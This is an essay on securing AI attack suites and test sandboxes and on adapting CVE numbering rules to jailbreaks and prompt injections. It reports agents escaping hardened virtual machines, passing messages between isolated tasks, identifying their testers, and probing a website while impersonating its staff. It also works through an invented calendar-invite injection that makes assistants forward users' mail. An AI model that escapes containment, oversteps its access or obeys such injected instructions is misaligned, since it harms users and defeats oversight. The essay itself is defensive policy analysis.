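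This matters for held-out sets as well as for containment. A custodian used to worry mainly about developers and criminals stealing its answers, but now it must also keep the answers from the model taking the test. It also can't assume the model won't work out where it is. In April, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, along with one of its human operators.

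### Security for dangerous attacks and agents

Most of the necessary precautions are ordinary computer security. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends limiting an agent's permissions, giving it login details that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. Together with the summer's incidents, this suggests a minimum for any custodian that holds dangerous attacks or runs agents with hacking tools:

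- It stores secret attacks and answers on encrypted machines that the test agents can't reach, logs every access, and lets nobody copy the whole collection alone.
- It keeps agents offline and gives them local copies of the tools they need. If a test really needs the internet, somebody senior approves a short list of sites.
- It gives invented targets names ending in ".test" or ".example", which the internet's naming rules reserve, so that no real website can share them.
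- It starts every run on a clean machine, where agents can't leave messages for one another.
- It has a person on duty who can stop a run, as well as software that watches for trouble.
- It attacks its own containment before testing each new generation of models.
- It keeps the transcripts, searches them for earlier incidents, and tells the people affected.

Some of these cost almost nothing, including the reserved names that would have prevented Irregular's mix-up. Others are expensive. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours. Arcadia Impact had trouble paying for three to maintain all of Inspect Evals.

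Testing the containment may cost even more. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and used its strongest models, with a great deal of computing power, to attack them. These agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. A small tester probably couldn't afford attacks on that scale, and might not be allowed to use the best attacking model.

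| Work | Security it needs | Who could afford it now |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping published attacks and scoring text replies | Backups and careful review of code changes | Any of the candidates |
| Keeping secret attacks that would spoil a test if they leaked but do little other harm | Encrypted storage, access logs and a few vetted staff | A well-funded nonprofit, or any of the larger candidates |
| Keeping attacks that unlock dangerous help from models in use | All of the above, plus protection against spies and a plan for warning developers | A government institute, a large AI company or an auditor with similar backing |
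| Running hacking agents with weakened safeguards | Tested isolation, live monitoring and staff on duty | The same organisations, if outsiders check the isolation |

Money is necessary but not enough, since OpenAI and UK AISI both had plenty. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, still thinks the companies should test their models' hacking abilities even more than outside evaluators should, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He has a point, since the companies make the models and can pay for the isolation, but that is no reason to let them hold everyone else's secret attacks.

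Smaller testers had trouble even after the summer's warnings. In October, agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff but got no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026). A joint body could spare small testers this risk by paying for a secure facility where all of them could run agents. It would have to keep a second facility ready, because an accident like UK AISI's would otherwise stop everyone's tests.

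The facility would also need regular rebuilding. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest cyber range UK AISI had built. The institute will need a harder range to tell the next models apart, and stronger isolation to contain any agent that can beat it.

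## What the rules of vulnerability databases offer and where they stop fitting

A custodian that stores its attacks safely still needs a clear way to refer to them. If two testers report the same jailbreak under different names, the developer may investigate it twice, or mistake the second report for a different jailbreak it has already fixed. Software companies had the same problem with ordinary flaws until 1999, when CVE began giving each publicly known flaw an identifier. Audrey Tang's proposed hub for AI attacks is modeled on CVE.

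CVE's rules are far more detailed than any that AI testers share, and some would work well for an attack suite. But many are written for mistakes in a particular piece of code, and a jailbreak usually doesn't fit that description.

### How a software flaw gets its number

If a researcher finds that a calendar program runs hidden code when it opens a malicious invitation, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out what happens next. The current version took effect on 25 August.

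1. **Report.** The researcher goes to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope fits best. A CNA is an organisation that may assign identifiers within a published scope, such as "Supplier X's products only". It is often the program's maker, so many vendors number the flaws in their own products. Open-source projects, national response teams and research groups can be CNAs too.
2. **Determination.** The CNA decides whether the report describes a vulnerability at all. An attacker must be able to exploit the weakness to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something, or to break a security policy.
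3. **Counting.** Two errors that need separate repairs get two identifiers. If one error matters only when the other occurs, they get one, and a CNA that can't tell whether the repairs are separate also assigns one. Programs that share the faulty code share an identifier.
4. **Reservation.** The CNA can reserve an identifier while the flaw is still secret, so that everyone working on the repair can use it. It may not assign one to a flaw that nobody expects to disclose.
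5. **Publication.** Once the CNA has disclosed the flaw, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record names an affected product, the type of flaw and a public source of information. It doesn't have to include code that exploits the flaw.
6. **Dispute.** Anyone may challenge the decision that a flaw exists, the number of identifiers or the wording. A record that stays in dispute carries a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

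Letting vendors number their own flaws creates a conflict of interest, since a vendor might refuse to admit that a flaw exists. The rules handle this fairly well once the flaw is public. If the vendor declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, must decide whether there is a flaw. If it finds one, it must get another CNA to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours. Before the flaw is public, a researcher whose report the vendor rejects has to use the dispute process, which can be slower.

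The August version also added a rule that a CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict the work of assigning and publishing it. A CNA that doesn't gives up its right to go first. AI testers should like this rule, because a company that accepted reports only from people who signed a broad non-disclosure agreement would probably lose that right.

### Names, scores, deadlines and exploits

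Speakers at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July stressed that a CVE record identifies a flaw but doesn't set its priority. To decide which flaws to deal with first, many organisations use NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE's records.

Coordinators and researchers set disclosure deadlines. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has traditionally published a flaw 45 days after first telling the vendor, whether or not a repair is ready. Google's Project Zero has traditionally allowed 90 days. CVE requires no particular deadline. Its 72-hour limit on publishing a record starts only when the CNA discloses the flaw, so a vendor could take a year to repair it without breaking that rule. Many companies have their own disclosure programmes, and in July 2026 the US Cybersecurity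 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on setting them up with the NSA and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands (Jamison 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

Working exploits are kept separately, in collections such as Metasploit. This separation lets a hospital look up a flaw, find out which of its machines are affected and discuss it with a supplier without handling the attack. An AI custodian could likewise publish a catalogue that names flaws and the models they affect, and keep the attacks in a closed store, perhaps at a different organisation.

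### The funding scare of April 2025

MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs CVE under a contract with CISA. The US government has always been the programme's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE program was about to expire. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that the website would stay up but MITRE would add no new records after 16 April. MITRE's Yosry Barsoum expected national databases, security tools and incident response to suffer. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that on the evening of 15 April CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months.

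Matt Hartman, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, later insisted that there had been "no funding issue", only a problem of contract administration. That may be right, but work stops when a contract isn't renewed in time, even if there is money to pay for it. Inspect Evals ran short under a contract worth £53,000. CVE's contract was hundreds of times larger, but both projects depended on one customer signing by a certain date.

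People quickly started building alternatives. A member of CVE's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over MITRE's work, and Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised numbering system, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE identifiers in case the supply stopped. The European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own vulnerability database, which builds on CVE identifiers and so supplements CVE more than it replaces it.

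The immediate danger passed before the extension ran out in March 2026. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and CVE's funding apparently moved from money left over in CISA's budget to a protected line, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" asked Pete Allor, a co-founder of the CVE Foundation who also sits on CVE's board, as the foundation began to reconsider its plans.

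But hardly anyone outside CISA and MITRE knows what the contract contains. In January a board member again asked to see it, but MITRE, the programme's secretariat, was "unable to fulfill that request" (CVE Board, 2026). The board approves changes to the CNA rules, but CSO Online describes it as largely advisory, with MITRE making the final decisions about how the programme runs. Without access to the main contract, the board isn't in a good position to tell whether the programme is safe.

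Who should control CVE in the long run is still unsettled. In September 2025 CISA argued that government should keep control because private bodies would put "shareholder value over national security". That objection is reasonable for a company, but the CVE Foundation has no shareholders. The Institute for Security and Technology wants other countries to help pay for a global catalogue with more open governance.

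*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law that guaranteed the funding but left the numbering rules to the board would address most of that concern.

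CVE's published records would have survived a lapse in funding because anyone can copy them, but a held-out set of attacks would be harder to save because it is kept private. Its custodian should give a second organisation a sealed copy from the start, with the legal right to use it if funding stops.

### More flaws than anyone can analyse

The CVE program recorded 48,171 flaws in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By mid-September 2026, the year's count had passed 67,000, and O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, forecast 96,000 by the end of December. VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 by mid-November, as Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. If the two counts cover the same records, the monthly pace roughly doubled in the autumn. VulnCheck attributes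 most of the year's increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The naming system has handled growth better than the scoring system. In April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every flaw in the National Vulnerability Database. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog dating from early 2024. At the same pace, they would cover well under half of the 2026 total.

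NIST now prioritises flaws that meet certain criteria, such as appearing in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026). Other flaws still get an entry, but NIST schedules them for analysis only if somebody asks and it has time. It moved its backlog of unanalysed flaws from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reported in August that NIST was asking the public how to modernise the database.

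Under one of the April changes, NIST no longer routinely gives its own severity score to a flaw that the CNA has already scored. Since the CNA is often the vendor, the only score a customer sees may now come from the company that made the mistake. NIST wanted to avoid duplicating work, which is understandable with so many submissions, but its score was also the independent check on the CNA's. An AI custodian can safely let companies help name flaws in their models, but it should reserve enough money to measure the success rates itself.

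CISA published a plan for better records in September 2026. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because the agency hadn't released the baseline figures needed to judge whether quality was improving.

An attack suite could run into the volume problem even sooner. In 12 days, contestants in Gray Swan's November competition made more than three times as many successful attempts as the number of flaws CVE recorded in all of 2025. Most of those attempts were presumably repeats and rewordings. A custodian couldn't record and properly review each one, so it would have to name methods of attack and file the individual prompts under them.

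### Attempts to number flaws in AI

CVE has been trying to decide what to do about AI since at least December 2024, when its AI working group was preparing a survey on which AI flaws are "CVE-able" (CVE Program, 2024). By October 2025, the group had a draft playbook for companies that release products with AI in them, covering prompt injection and faults in how software loads a model file (CVE Board, 2025). The group thought most problems arose in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

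The binding rules of August 2026 contain very little of this. They mention AI only as an example in a rule that forbids CNAs to decide based solely on the type of technology. So a CNA can't reject a report just because it concerns a language model, but the rules include no AI-specific guidance for judging one.

Some flaws in AI products already clearly qualify for vulnerability databases. A bug in model-loading software that lets an attacker take over the computer, for example, is an ordinary software flaw. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) studied AI-related entries in the CVE list from 2021 to 2025, using categories that included one for attacks on the AI itself and one for its supply chain.

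The disagreement is about whether CVEs should apply to models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit CVE's definition. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has a reason to prefer that answer, but the argument has some force. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward private mail clearly harms confidentiality. But a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain something dangerous may leave every computer involved working normally, and the victim is a third party. CVE's definition would cover that case only if the chatbot's refusal rules count as a security policy.

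Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, by contrast, calls for new standards for AI flaws within trusted systems such as CVE. Security teams would not have to follow a second catalogue, but CVE would have to take on AI flaws while it struggles with the flaws it already covers.

The AI Vulnerability Database, a separate project, classifies AI failures by the stage of development at which they arise. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* welcomes it but argues that AI-specific problems still lack identifiers like CVE's and that this slows repairs. The database evidently hasn't become the common naming system, and it has no equivalent of CVE's network of vendors that have agreed to answer reports and follow the rules.

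*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, is closer to what an attack suite needs. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and protect researchers from legal action, and a way to send one report to everyone the flaw affects. Parts of this exist separately, such as the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange between companies, but the neutral hub that Tang suggested does not exist.

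The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let AI companies assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find, including flaws in other people's software. The companies would have to supply evidence that others can reproduce, have people check it, and leave flaws in a product to its maker if that maker is already a CNA. For other products, they could assign an identifier after 72 hours if nobody else had. The pilot will initially run for six months, and its requirements don't explain how to assign identifiers to jailbreaks or prompt injections.

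### One attack on three models

An invented example shows how CVE's rules would handle an attack. A tester hides an instruction in a calendar invitation that tells an AI assistant to forward the user's mail. Using a dummy mailbox, the tester tries it 200 times on each of three companies' assistants. A judge records the successes, and a person reads every reply it marked as one, because a judge that wrongly marked 2% of failures as successes could have produced Company C's entire result.

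| Assistant | Successes in 200 attempts | Rate | The company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 40% | Accepts that this is a flaw |
| Company B | 24 | 12% | Says its filter was never meant to catch everything |
| Company C | 4 | 2% | Says the rate is too low to matter |

CVE's rules would usually lead to three identifiers, because the companies' models don't share code as far as outsiders can tell and each company can repair its own. The rules also call for separate identifiers when a CNA is unsure whether products share the vulnerable code. An app built on Company A's model would probably come under A's identifier.

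But another rule could reduce the three to one. When several products are vulnerable because they use the same functionality or specification, and there is no secure way to use it, they share a single identifier. Language models read their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, and nobody has a guaranteed way to separate the two. The flaw could therefore be treated as part of the design these products share. Its single identifier would cover nearly every assistant that reads other people's messages and might never be closed, so it would be useless for tracking repairs.

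Rewordings make flaws harder to count. Suppose the tester writes the instruction in 20 ways. If Company A retrains its model to resist all 20, there was one flaw. If it adds a filter that catches only five, somebody has to decide whether the other 15 are new flaws or the old one, incompletely repaired, and CVE's rules allow either. The right number therefore depends on a repair that Company A hasn't yet made when the CNA has to choose.

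Four names would work better than one or three. One would identify the hidden calendar instruction as a method of attack, and the other three would identify separate findings linked to it, one for each company's assistant. Each finding would list the model version, the safeguards in use, the number of attempts and the success rate. The 20 wordings would be kept in the closed store under the method's name. If the tester later tried a fourth company's assistant, the catalogue would add a finding under the same method.

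**Who should assign identifiers?** Suppose companies A and B are CNAs for their own products and company C isn't. A assigns an identifier within a day or two. B refuses, citing a rule that getting past "inherently imperfect detection" shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. That rule makes sense for antivirus software, which will always miss some viruses, but the flawed product here is the assistant that forwarded the mail, and B's filter is only one of its defences. A Root might well side with the tester, though the tester would have to open a dispute or publish first. The flaw in C's product goes to a CNA with a broader scope, or to a CNA of last resort, which handles flaws that no other CNA covers.

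The same attack could therefore have an identifier at one company, be disputed at another and be waiting in a queue at a third. The rules don't require a company to check whether its rivals have the same problem. That is tolerable for software, where a bug in one calendar program usually doesn't affect another. But attacks on AI models often transfer between models, so one body should name the method and try it on every model it can reach. The companies could assign identifiers to the findings about their own products, under CVE's time limits.

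**When does it count as fixed?** A CVE record should list the versions in which the flaw is fixed, and usually the faulty code is gone from them. Suppose that Company A's update cuts the attack's successes to 2 in 200 attempts, and Company B's cuts them to none. A's update is a big improvement, but at 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. B's result still leaves some doubt, because 200 straight failures would happen about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 1.5%. B would need about 300 attempts without a success to show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 to show it was below 0.1%.

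Company C, which changed nothing, now has the worst result of the three. Its argument about the low rate was weak from the start, because an attacker who sent the invitation to 10,000 users could expect about 200 to lose their mail.

CVE's rules allow identifiers for flaws that can be exploited only some of the time, such as software bugs that work only when two events happen in the right order within a fraction of a second. AI findings lack a repair that takes the success rate to zero and keeps it there. Instead of "fixed", the catalogue should use a status such as "below 1% on 12 November", based on a limit that the custodian chose before the test. The test should include some of the held-out wordings, and the status should lapse when the developer changes the model.

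### Attacks and models that CVE would leave out

CVE's rules exclude some flaws that an attack suite has to cover. CVE Numbering Authorities shouldn't assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. So GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release, would have no entries however badly it did in testing, even though entries would help testers of the next version decide which old attacks to try.

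Held-out attacks also fit CVE's rules poorly, because a flaw with a CVE identifier must be made public or lose the identifier. A custodian would need identifiers for attacks that stay private. It could publish each identifier with a hash of the attack, then add the attack to the public catalogue when retiring it.

A CVE record must link to public information about the specific flaw. This is mostly harmless for software because customers can install the repair. But for a jailbreak that still works on a downloadable model, a precise description might be most of what an attacker needs. The public record could give the model, the type of harm and the success rate, with the details available only to approved reviewers.

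### Rules that would still work

A published scope is probably the most useful thing to borrow. CVE's rules settle which organisation acts first, which one steps in if the first does nothing, and how long each has to act. The rules require very little trust between the parties, which suits competing companies. Arcadia Impact promised a first response to reports within three days, about the same limit as CVE's, but no other organisation was responsible for stepping in if it was late.

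The "disputed" tag would let a custodian publish a finding before its disagreement with the developer is resolved. CVE's board members disagree about how much to rely on the tag. In October 2025, some wanted a group with several points of view to make final decisions on records that had stayed in dispute, while others preferred to publish both sides and let readers judge. Publishing both sides works when readers can test the claim themselves, but few customers could rerun a secret attack on a closed model, so an AI catalogue needs someone to rule on disputed findings. The CVE Foundation's *Improving CVE* also sensibly proposes a ticket system that would let anyone affected by a problem with an identifier follow progress on it.

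The people deciding also need a rule about their own conflicts of interest. When a complaint under CVE's code of conduct reached the board in January 2026, members had to draft changes to the code to cover possible conflicts, though they agreed that this shouldn't delay the complaint. They favoured giving the complaint to a small group without conflicts and keeping everyone else out of the decision. A new body would do better to write such a rule before it has a case, particularly if its members include AI companies, since antivirus vendors' experience with AMTSO showed how quickly members start counting votes.

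CVE gives notice and takes comments before it changes its rules, and it doesn't apply new rules to old records. An AI custodian should also give notice and take comments, but it should be more careful about leaving old records unchanged, because it may discover that a judge has been miscounting for a year. It could then rescore the stored replies and publish the new figure beside the old one, with the date and the reason for the change.

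Deadlines need the most adjustment. A developer can often block an attack on a hosted model within hours, so a 45-day deadline would leave users exposed longer than necessary. Retraining takes longer, so a custodian could give developers a week for a temporary defence and about a month for a lasting one. It could then publish the attack's name, the affected models and the latest success rates, but keep the attack itself in the closed store while it still worked.
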